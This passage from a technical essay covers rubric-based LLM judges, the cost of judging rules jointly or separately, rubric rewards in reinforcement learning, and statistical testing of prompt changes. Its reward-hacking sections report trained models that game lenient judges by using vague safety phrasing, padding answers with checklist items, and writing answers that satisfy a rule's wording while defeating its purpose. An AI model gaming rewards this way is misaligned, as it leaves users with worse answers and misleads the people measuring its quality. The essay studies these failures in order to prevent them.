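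By default, Autorubric prompts for an explanation with every verdict, which is close to the setting that did worst here. Asking for the verdict before the explanation may help. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared giving the verdict first, giving the explanation first, and giving no explanation, always in separate calls. Putting the verdict before the explanation was the most accurate in five of eight settings.

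### The same judges in both modes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a later paper by the two researchers behind Autorubric, uses Autorubric to compare the modes. They ran three inexpensive current models on each of nine sets of human-labeled cases, once with separate calls and once with joint calls. The table shows how joint evaluation changed accuracy, in percentage points, with the shortest rule lists at the top.

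| Cases | Rules per case | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chats (HealthBench) | 2.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Long answers to everyday questions (LFQA) | 3 | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 4 | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | 5 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | 5 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
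| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 6 | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| Chemistry exam answers (RiceChem) | 6.8 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Dialogue turns (FED) | 8 | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 10 | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |

Joint evaluation did better in 13 of the 27 comparisons and worse in 11. Only four differences were statistically significant: Luna's and Gemini's gains on the essays, Luna's loss on the long answers, and Gemini's loss on HelpSteer2. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two gains remained significant. Of the 23 comparisons that were not significant even before correction, 16 had data precise enough to make a difference of more than five points unlikely, and seven were inconclusive.

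The essay gains may come from more generous scoring rather than a better reading of the essays. In separate calls, Luna scored the essays 1.28 levels below the human raters on a five-level scale, and Gemini scored them 0.77 levels below. Joint evaluation made both judges more generous, narrowing the gaps to 1.05 and 0.67 levels. DeepSeek became slightly harsher and lost accuracy. In the September experiment, a shift towards yes made a lenient judge worse, but here a shift in the same direction helped because the judges were too strict. Nearly half of the essay labels also fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which favours a generous judge.

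Without the essays, joint evaluation changed accuracy by −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, none of them clearly different from zero. Longer lists of rules didn't make joint evaluation worse either. Its two significant losses came with three and four rules per case. On all four sets with six or more rules, the average change across the three judges was slightly positive.

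Many more verdicts changed than these averages show. Luna's verdicts differed between separate and joint calls on 24.3% of rules, DeepSeek's on 22.6% and Gemini's on 11.6%. But when the researchers repeated identical joint calls on about a tenth of the cases, 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of verdicts changed, respectively. So more than half of the apparent effect of the mode was ordinary variation between runs. The joint runs also came eight days after the separate ones, and an unannounced model update in between could account for some of the rest.

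### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the strength of the judge. Joint evaluation hurt Qwen2.5-3B badly, GPT-OSS-20B much less, and the three newer models hardly at all on average. So builders who use a very small judge to save money have the best reason to separate the rules. But judge strength doesn't explain the PRIMEAPE result, where even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in separate calls with rationales.

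The way the labels were collected may explain some of that. PRIMEAPE's annotators judged each pair on all five qualities in one sitting and wrote a reason for each, which is almost the same task as a joint call with rationales. If an annotator who found an answer irrelevant also became more critical of its truthfulness, a joint judge with the same tendency would agree with the annotator more often. Only one person labelled each pair, so these tendencies couldn't be averaged out across annotators.

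The September experiment may have had the opposite bias. Its reference verdicts came from three models, and if those models judged one rule at a time, their verdicts would resemble those of a judge that does the same. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, is also from the same family as one of the judges.

Some rules also benefit more than others from being judged together. Whether a chemistry answer mentions a particular fact has little to do with the other facts on the list. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the chemistry and medical sets had yes-or-no rules, and judging each rule separately changed the results on either set by at most 2.2 points. Relevance, naturalness and truthfulness overlap, and a judge that sees all of them can tell how they are meant to differ. If it is asked only about naturalness, it may count a factual error against the answer because it has no truthfulness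 rule to count it under.

The medical list has rules of both kinds. A separate call should suit the rule that an answer asks about age and pregnancy before suggesting a dose. The rule against recommending a visit for minor ailments is riskier in its own call, because the judge no longer sees the emergency rule that limits it. The builder can write the exception into the rule, but must then find every rule that depends on another.

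Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the essays and the long answers both used broad qualities but moved in opposite directions. These experiments also didn't test any list as long as the medical one, which has 20 rules. PRIMEAPE has five criteria, and the longest list in the nine sets has ten and was tested on only 25 dialogues. Interference might still grow on longer lists and give separate calls an advantage that these experiments couldn't detect.

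### What the extra calls cost

Suppose the medical judge has 200 tokens of instructions, the answer it must check is 1,000 tokens long, and each of the 20 rules takes 40 tokens. The input is then

joint: 200 + 1,000 + 20 × 40 = 2,000 tokens

separate: 20 × (200 + 1,000 + 40) = 24,800 tokens

Judging each of the 20 rules in its own call takes 12.4 times as much input as judging them all in one call, because the judge reads the same answer 20 times. The ratio rises with the length of the answer. For a 10,000-token conversation, one call takes 11,000 input tokens and separate calls take 204,800, nearly 19 times as many.

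The bill rises less than this because it also includes the judge's output. Suppose the judge writes 50 tokens per rule in either mode, and an output token costs six times as much as an input token, as it did for GPT-5.4 in Lail's experiments. Both modes then produce 1,000 output tokens, which cost as much as 6,000 input tokens.

Prompt caching reduces the difference further. Many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if it matches the opening of a recent one. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the first separate call costs as much as 1,240 normal input tokens, and each of the other 19 costs as much as 160. The next table gives the totals in input-token equivalents.

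| What the bill includes | One joint call | 20 separate calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2,000 | 24,800 | 12.4 |
| Input and output | 8,000 | 30,800 | 3.9 |
| Input and output, with caching | 8,000 | 10,280 | 1.3 |

The last row assumes that the answer comes before the rule in the prompt, because a cache can reuse only the text before the first difference between prompts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* put the rule first, so the cache covered the fixed instructions but almost never the answer, and Luna's calls were billed at full price for nearly every copy of it. Placing the rule last would fix this, though the researchers didn't test whether that affects the verdicts. A call also gets the cached price only if it arrives after the provider has stored the shared text.

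Even with the rule first, separate evaluation cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek, though it took 4.9 times as many requests. Output made up most of the cost in both modes. It was higher with separate calls, partly because the models reasoned more in total when they started afresh on every rule. Luna used about twice as many reasoning tokens this way. These cases had between two and ten rules and fairly short texts, so the cost multiple should be larger with 20 rules and long conversations.

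Decision models, the main subject of that study, avoid most of this cost. They read a whole rule list in one request and return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. One of them, Jev, judged all nine sets for about six cents, while Luna cost $1.84 with separate calls. Jev's accuracy differed significantly from the three language models' in only 8 of 27 comparisons, and it did better in four of those. The study didn't test whether rules in the same request affect each other's answers, so Jev may have its own form of interference.

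### Repeating the joint call instead

A builder willing to pay more could instead run the joint prompt several times and combine the results. Lail tried repetition on RewardBench 2, with GPT-5.4 giving each answer one overall score. Averaging eight scores raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. It cost only five times as much as a single score because the eight replies came from one request, and the provider charged for its input once. The first repeats helped most. Accuracy reached 77.3% with two scores and 78.4% with three.

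Judging all the rules together twice may cost no more than judging each rule once in its own call. In the comparison above, output made up 68% of the cost of joint evaluation for Luna and 76% for Gemini. If their providers also charged for input only once, a second reply would raise the cost to about 1.7 times that of a single joint call for Luna and 1.8 times for Gemini, roughly what separate evaluation cost.

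However, most of the gain on RewardBench 2 came from breaking ties, which Lail counted as errors. Averaging eight scores reduced the number of ties from 353 to 77. Correct choices rose by only about 170 while 276 ties disappeared, so outright wrong choices must have risen by about 100. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, accuracy under the benchmark's half-point rule would have risen only from about 82% to 84%. The actual gain under that rule depends on how many ties included the correct answer.

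Yes-or-no verdicts have no such ties to break, and repetition seems to help them less. Rao and Callison-Burch took three or five votes per criterion from the same model on 80 chatbot conversations, scored on mostly graded criteria and one yes-or-no criterion. Accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash and fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano. It rose by 2.1 to 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but that model's agreement with the labels stayed close to chance. They ran each configuration only once, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

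Voting can't remove systematic errors, and mixing models may not help much, because different models often make the same mistakes. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9, while the best judge alone scored 49.4. When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on 69% of the same comparisons. Changing the order of the rules between repeats should help more with errors that depend on a rule's position, as it did for some judges in the experiments with rotated lists.

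None of these researchers compared separate calls with repeated joint calls on the same checklist and budget, so we still don't know which is the better use of the money. A builder can also group related rules in one call, or move only the rule whose errors would do the most harm into its own call. Doing this for the emergency-care rule raises the input from 2,000 tokens to 3,200, far below the 24,800 needed to give all 20 rules their own calls.

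## When the judge's verdicts are the training reward

When a judge only monitors answers, how often it makes a mistake depends on which answers it receives. Suppose it sometimes accepts "see a doctor if it gets worse" as sending the user to emergency care. If few answers contain that phrase, the mistake is rare. In training, however, the assistant writes several answers to each question, gets a reward from the judge for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored best. The vague phrase is easier to produce than a correct decision about who needs an ambulance, so the assistant will use it more often. The reward then rises without the answers getting better, which researchers call reward hacking.

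Training therefore makes both a missing rule and an overloaded prompt more harmful. If no rule addresses a failure, the assistant loses no reward for it. If a crowded prompt makes the judge misread its rules, random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that consistently favour one kind of answer train the assistant to write that kind.

### From verdicts to a reward

The usual reward gives each rule i a weight w and a verdict v, which is 1 if the rule's description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't:

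reward = (sum of w_i × v_i over all rules) / (sum of the positive weights)

A rule that describes something to avoid has a negative weight, so it can lower the numerator but doesn't count in the denominator.

Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the judge applies five rules to two answers. Answer A tells the user to call an ambulance and names likely causes in technical language. Answer B names the same causes in plain words but advises seeing a doctor only if the pain gets worse.

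| Rule | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the user to emergency care | 3 | yes | no |
| Asks about other medicines | 2 | no | no |
| Names likely causes | 1 | yes | yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | no | yes |
| Avoids medical jargon | 2 | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.4** | **0.5** |

The unsafe answer wins because the last two rules check almost the same quality, so plain wording gets four points and emergency care gets three. Without the jargon rule, A would get 4/8 = 0.50 and B would get 3/8 = 0.375. The builder never decided that wording should matter more than emergency care, but adding a redundant rule had that effect.

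Now suppose the judge is lenient. It accepts B's vague advice as emergency care and passes A's technical wording on both language rules, so both answers score 0.8. Most of the training experiments described here use GRPO or a close variant, which compares answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Tied rewards became more common when a small judge was given all the rules at once. When all the responses being compared receive the same reward, their advantages are zero, so these ties gave the assistant no training signal.

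A judge that is lenient only about emergency care would do more harm, because B would outscore A, 0.8 to 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how small a gap in reward is. In a group of two, the higher-scoring answer always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower-scoring one −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.4 or by 0.01.

### Misread rules and missing rules

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of exploitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' verdicts. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

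Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rules that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the model's new credit was unearned. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward.

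The researchers sorted the judge's 53,447 wrongly given credits into three roughly equally common kinds. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a rule, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a mention of the right topic when the rule required a precise claim. In the most common specific failure, which made up 33% of cases, the rule required two things and the answer supplied only one. The medical company's rule about age, pregnancy and other medicines could easily lead to this mistake. Splitting it into three rules would help but also lengthen the list.

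All the judges in this experiment, including the panel, applied every rule in one call. Without a comparison run that used separate calls, we can't tell how many of the misreadings came from crowding. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge and tracks how training exploits them. A similar set-up could test overload by comparing training against the same judge with a short prompt and with a crowded one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to reduce misreadings by prioritizing rules that code can check and showing the judge only the evidence it needs for the others.

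More accurate verdicts can't make up for missing rules. The panel of three models applied the rules and preferred the answers from the model given medical training with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel compared the answers without any rules, it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

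Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rules caused this by mostly rewarding additions. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer, but impossible to list every way it could be misleading or long-winded. Their evidence is only correlational. Adding prohibitions also may not be enough to fix the problem. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, training with and without rules about pitfalls gave the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, perhaps because the model that wrote those rules was bad at predicting what would go wrong.

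### How designers avoided one long list

Early systems had lists of rules about as long as the medical company's, but their designers didn't ask a judge to apply a whole list at once. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice. People tried to make Sparrow break one named rule at a time, then reported whether it had. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model that takes a conversation and a single rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. Adding a twenty-fourth rule would require one more query but wouldn't make the others longer.

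It would also require more human labels. Sparrow improved on most rules, but not on several for which the researchers had gathered less data, including those on stereotypes and medical advice.

Sparrow's reward added the plain average over all the rules to a score for how much people would like the answer. With an average, any one violation lowers the reward only slightly. If an answer is certain to follow 22 of the 23 rules and has a 1% chance of following the other, the average is still 0.96. The researchers used the geometric mean to choose among finished answers. It would be 0.82 here, so the likely violation lowers the score about four times as much.

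Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human harmfulness labels with a model's choices between two answers. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each of 182,831 comparisons, applying each to about 11,400. The resulting labels trained a preference model, which then supplied the reward. This model learned from all 16 principles, although each labeling prompt contained only one. The researchers found it more robust than a preference model trained with a single principle. In an earlier stage, where a model revised its own answers, using more principles didn't raise harmlessness scores.

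With random sampling, however, each rule guides only a small share of the comparisons. If the medical company drew one of its 20 rules for each comparison, the judge would use the emergency rule in only 5% of them. Sampling didn't prevent reward hacking either. When trained for too long, Anthropic's models answered most hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

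In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a list of principles was necessary. They compared 20 specific principles discouraging five traits, such as a stated desire for power, with a general instruction to do what is best for humanity. The preference model trained on the general instruction was only slightly worse at discouraging the five traits. A chatbot trained with it was almost as harmless as one trained with Anthropic's usual method. The specific principles gave finer control over particular harms, while the general instruction left important value judgments to a model whose reasoning nobody could inspect.

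This is good evidence that a capable model can fill in the details of a familiar standard. It is weaker evidence about overload, because the specific principles also went into the prompt one at a time. A general instruction also wouldn't include the medical company's policy on doses.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) weighs rules outside the prompt. It breaks a safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that a refusal contains judgmental language. The researchers fitted a function that turns the results for these statements into a safety score, and combined it with a reward model trained only for helpfulness. *C3AI* (2025) kept general principles but used a statistical method to cut 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 before training.

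Much of the later research replaced the fixed list with a new one for every question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o read reference answers to 20,166 medical questions and wrote about 155,000 rules, but only seven or eight for a typical question. One rule, for a patient with severe acidosis, requires the response to recommend about 150 units of bicarbonate over the first four hours, which no general list would include. Training with a fixed set of generic rules, such as "response is concise", worked less well.

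Lists like these cover a great deal while keeping each prompt short, so broad coverage is less likely to overload the judge. They suit questions with a reference answer. But a company policy that applies to every conversation still has to appear in every list, and a model that writes the lists may leave it out.

### One score for the whole list

*Rubrics as Rewards* also compared two ways to turn a list of rules into a reward. In the rule-by-rule version, GPT-4o-mini checked each rule independently, and a program computed the weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential rules, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. In the single-prompt version, the judge received all the rules, labelled by importance, and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward and tested it on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice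 science questions. The single-prompt version gave the strongest results overall.

This is a serious objection to the overload view. If putting all the rules in one prompt made the judge much less accurate, training with separate checks should have produced the better model, especially with a judge as weak as GPT-4o-mini.

A shorter list didn't help either. Training on only the essential rules gave a HealthBench score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for training on all the rules. If the proportion of essential rules matched that in the larger medical dataset, the shorter list had two or three rules per question.

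One answer to the objection is that results from lists of seven or eight rules are weak evidence about lists of 20 or 50. The single-prompt version also let the judge weigh the rules itself instead of using hand-picked weights, so it may have won because those weights were bad. Finally, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit its grading errors would have scored better than it deserved.

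*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) avoids this last problem by using different judges for training and testing. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with several rewards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the answers on HealthBench's detailed rules and, separately, on criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were never used in training. The doctors' criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular user.

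| Reward | Doctors' criteria | HealthBench rules |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| One verdict per rule, summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Whole list, one score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Same rules in groups, each group all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The single score beat the sum on both measures, so the objection still holds. But the experiment also suggests a reason for this result that has little to do with how accurately the judge applies each rule. When scores are summed, a correct emergency referral can add no more to the total than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to write.

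The researchers confirmed this before training the model by editing 300 of its answers. Naming one more item from the checklist, without discussing it, raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. After training, the model's reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters. It failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

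A judge that sees the whole list and gives one score can score a response low for missing an emergency, even if it has ten small merits. One rule then affects the credit given for others, which would count as interference on a checklist but seems useful here. The result shows that a builder can get more accurate verdicts from separate calls and still train a worse model by adding them up. It doesn't show that a judge can give 20 accurate verdicts in one call. In the earlier experiments where joint calls returned a verdict per rule, the trained models were slightly worse.

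The all-or-nothing groups address the same weakness without relying on the judge's overall impression. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets every rule in the group. The researchers' method, in the last row, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as one that denies credit if the answer delays urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered the score on the doctors' criteria by 2.3 points, which is similar to the variation between training runs. Merging everything into one dimension did equally well on those criteria, but in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer then received the same reward.

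On scientific questions, giving the whole list one score recovered at most 3.2 points of the lost quality, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. The researchers think a long list overburdens the judge when its rules demand real derivations. Among these training experiments, this is the closest anyone comes to blaming prompt overload, but the explanation is a guess because the researchers didn't measure the judge's accuracy on those rules.

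With every medical reward in the table, the trained model scored below the untrained model's 54.1 on the doctors' criteria. The single score recovered 38% of the loss seen with the summed reward, and grouping the unchanged rules recovered 32%. Missing rules may account for some of the remaining loss. Under grouping, the model can also still raise its reward by adding material, because the group scores are summed.

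### Choosing rules that separate answers

A rule that every answer meets gives every answer the same credit, so it contributes nothing to learning. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, built a method around this fact. For each question, it works as follows:

1. A model reads eight sample answers and proposes rules.
2. If more than two of the answers meet a rule, the model splits it into narrower ones.
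3. A filter discards any rule that favours answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from GPT-4o.
4. Another filter discards rules that largely repeat existing ones.
5. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, and the remaining rules get weights.

The average list grew from 7.4 rules to about 20. The judge checks each rule separately, so a longer list doesn't put more rules in any one prompt. The researchers tested the lists on JudgeBench, using 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without rules and 42.9% with rules that a model had written from the question alone. Rules written after seeing sample answers raised accuracy to 66.8%, and the full method reached 73.3%.

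Two answers often meet the same number of rules. If such ties counted as errors, they could explain much of the drop to 42.9%, so a score below the 50% expected from random guessing may not show that rules do harm. Either way, the best list was also the longest, so an argument for short lists has to rest on how many rules a judge can handle in one prompt, not on how many are worth checking.

Shen and colleagues also explain mathematically why redundant rules are worth so little. They show that, under certain assumptions,

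chance of picking the worse answer ≤ exp(−½ × signal² / noise)

The signal is the weighted sum of how strongly each rule favors the better answer, and the noise is the variance of the rules' combined errors. For m equally good rules with equal weights, where any two rules' errors have a correlation of ρ, signal²/noise is m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) times its value for one rule. With independent errors, ten rules make this ratio ten times as high as it is for one rule. With a correlation of 0.5, ten rules make it only 1.8 times as high, and 20 rules make it 1.9 times as high.

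The researchers' weights reduce the influence of correlated rules, using correlations estimated without human labels. For two nearly identical rules, like those on plain language and jargon, the formula leaves each with about 71% of its normal weight. Together they count as about 1.4 rules instead of two, so the correction is partial. It still seemed to help when the researchers let the search run until 20 rejections. Accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, while accuracy with the corrected weights barely changed. That drop is 13 pairs, so it could be due to chance.

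When the method supplied the training reward, Qwen3-4B's reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10 to 20% for other model-written lists. Those percentages aren't comparable, because each list defines its own reward. The trained models also did better on HealthBench's hard cases, including a 12.5-point gain in completeness for Qwen3-4B. But completeness is scored against detailed rules, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, that kind of score rose while the answers got worse by the doctors' criteria.

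Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, chose shorter lists of rules. They first deleted a few rules at random from an existing training set in which most examples had at least seven. A reward model trained on the shortened lists lost at most 0.42 percentage points of accuracy from a baseline of 95.65%. This suggests that some rules were redundant, but, as with the two overdose rules earlier, it doesn't show that all the rules could be removed.

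One method compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, quotes the passages that differ, and turns the differences into a few rules. In one example, the longer of two company summaries stops mid-sentence. An 8-billion-parameter judge without rules preferred it for its detail. After the method produced a rule that the summary must be complete, the judge chose the other answer.

Across three benchmarks, average accuracy was 76.4% with no rules, 79.0% with rules written in one step, and 85.8% with rules drawn from contrasts between answers. But the model that writes the rules sees both answers first, so it may already have done much of the judging. For example, if only one answer stops mid-sentence, the rule "Must not stop mid-sentence" nearly decides the verdict. Liu and colleagues didn't train a model against these rules, and a list written for one pair of answers may miss errors in the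 next answer.

*PReMISE* (2026) tests how easily an answer can satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. One model reads a rule and tries to write such an answer, a judge scores it from 0 to 10, and another model decides, without seeing the score, whether the answer is an exploit. For rules that the paper's method extracted from human preferences, 46.4% of attempts were exploits that scored at least 7. Specific rules were easier to exploit because they gave the first model a precise target. For some vaguer lists of rules, the rate was around 30%.

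The researchers then edited the rules, using the successful attacks as examples. An edit could limit when a rule applies, cap the score, or name something that must not earn credit. They limited each rule to 150 words and two clauses against gaming so that repeated edits couldn't keep making it longer. The edits cut successful exploits to 36.0%, while agreement between judges fell from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed at about 65%, so a builder who measured only accuracy would have missed the improvement.

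These rates are rough, since people agreed with only 73% of the checking model's exploit labels. The researchers also left training a model against the edited rules to later work. Unlike the attacker, a model in training can't read the rules, but it gets many thousands of attempts, and training reinforces those that earn a high reward.

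## Testing whether a rule helps

The medical company suspects that one of its 20 rules, which requires answers to warn about alcohol, does more harm than good. It can check with a prompt ablation, which means running the judge on the same answers with and without the rule and comparing both sets of verdicts with a doctor's. The runs take an afternoon, but getting the right labels and working out how large a difference could be due to chance are harder.

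### Setting up the comparison

The company draws 500 answers at random from recent traffic. A doctor records whether each answer satisfies each of the 20 rules, and separately judges whether the answer as a whole is fit to send. If the company instead counted an answer as fit when it satisfied all 20 rules, the alcohol rule would be part of the label, and the test would favour keeping that rule.

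Deleting the rule may improve the verdicts on the other 19 rules, and the rule-by-rule labels show whether it does. It can also change the overall verdict simply because an answer can no longer fail for omitting the warning. Only the doctor's overall label shows whether that change is an improvement.

The company sets aside 300 answers for a final test and uses the other 200 while editing the prompt. It can test prompts on the editing set as often as it likes, but it uses the final set only once, to test the prompt it has chosen. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, warns that prompts tuned repeatedly against the same cases may improve on those cases and fail on new ones. Near-identical answers should go into the same set, or the final test will partly repeat the editing set.

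Both prompts should run in the same session, and the full prompt should run twice to show how much the verdicts vary when the prompt stays the same. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of judges that check the work of AI agents, shows how much verdicts can change between runs. The researchers reran two judge prompts, without changing a byte of either, on a newer version of the software that runs the model, with the randomness setting at zero. One prompt gave the same verdict as before in 392 of 400 cases, the other in only 289. The second judge also had to reply in a new format, but a check found that the format alone changed no decisions. A builder who compared last month's run with today's could easily mistake changes like these for the effect of a rule.

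### How large a gap could be chance

Suppose the company runs the final test and counts how often each prompt's overall verdict matches the doctor's.

| | Right without the alcohol rule | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the full prompt** | 240 | 13 |
| **Wrong with the full prompt** | 23 | 24 |

The full prompt is right on 253 answers and the shorter one on 263, a gap of 3.3 points in favour of deleting the rule. The two prompts differ on only 36 answers, and the other 264 say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for two classifiers run on the same cases, therefore uses only the 36:

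chi-squared = (23 − 13)² / (23 + 13) = 2.78

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that if the prompts were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one test in ten. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version that subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, which here gives a statistic of 2.25 and a p-value of 0.13. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses an exact test that treats each disagreement as a coin flip, which here also gives 0.13.

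Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of answers would give a p-value of 0.24, because this ignores that some answers are hard for both prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences case by case for this reason.

This doesn't show that the rule is harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 7.2 points, so deleting the rule might have raised accuracy by about seven points or lowered it by about half a point.

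A claim that one rule lowered accuracy by two points is even weaker. On 300 answers, two points is six answers. If that difference came from 21 wins against 15, for example, the p-value is 0.32. If the prompts disagree on 12% of answers, as they do here, the company would need about 2,350 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gap, compared with about 780 if they disagreed on only 4%. Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases for a five-point gap. Because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, a two-point gap would need at least 2,500 by the same guideline.

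Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find, as Card and colleagues point out. With 36 disagreements, the p-value drops below 0.05 only when one prompt wins by at least 24 to 12, a gap of four points. If the rule actually lowers accuracy by two points, the test will reach significance about one time in six, and when it does, the result will overstate the drop at least twofold.

Errors on the same answer are often linked, so the 6,000 verdicts from 300 answers and 20 rules aren't independent observations. To test for interference, the company can count how many of the other 19 verdicts improved and how many worsened on each answer, then test whether the average net change differs from zero. This uses more information than an all-or-nothing score and still treats each answer as one case.

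Testing every rule in turn also raises the chance of a false positive. If none of the 20 rules had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. With 36 disagreements, one prompt would then have to win 28 to 8, a gap of 6.7 points. Mandujano Reyes (2026) argues in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that comparisons of more than two systems need both pairing and a correction. When *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such tests, reanalysed a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant after correction. The company can largely avoid needing such a large gap by screening all 20 rules on the editing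 set and testing only the most promising deletion on the final set.

### Generic advice, tested

Commey ran this kind of ablation on prompts for writing rather than judging. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data as JSON (a strict format that programs can read), answering questions from supplied sources with citations, and following instructions about format and refusals. A program checked every output, and a case passed only if it passed every check.

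One condition added a short reminder to follow instructions, which barely changed the results. The others added a full "improved" system prompt, general guidance worded to avoid conflict with the task, or generic rules in the user's message. The table gives passes out of 30.

| Model and task | Baseline | Generic rules | Full improved prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
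| Llama 3, answers from sources | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, answers from sources | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Only four cases failed at baseline, so in the least favourable split, 21 cases went from pass to fail and 4 from fail to pass, which still gives a p-value below 0.001. Compounding across checks doesn't fully explain the fall either, since the share of individual checks passed dropped from 91% to 51%. The same generic rules raised Qwen's score on extraction from 4 to 22, so a builder who tested only extraction would have adopted them.

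The smaller drops are much less certain. Commey treats Llama's fall from 19 to 16 as a decline, but a net loss of three cases can't be statistically significant, however the disagreements split. Qwen's fall from 26 to 21 with the non-conflicting guidance can't be either, since the lowest possible exact p-value is 0.06. The experiment shows that generic rules can do serious harm, but leaves open whether guidance that avoids conflict does any harm.

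An appendix reports an earlier run on 20 extraction cases, a set later expanded to 30. Llama passed all 20 with the baseline prompt and 18 with the improved one. In the later run, it passed none with the baseline prompt, probably because the later checks rejected JSON with any other text around it, though the prompts may also have changed. Because a change in scoring can reverse the result, anyone testing a judge prompt should decide how to count ties, unreadable replies and "cannot assess" verdicts before comparing prompts.

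### When rules overlap

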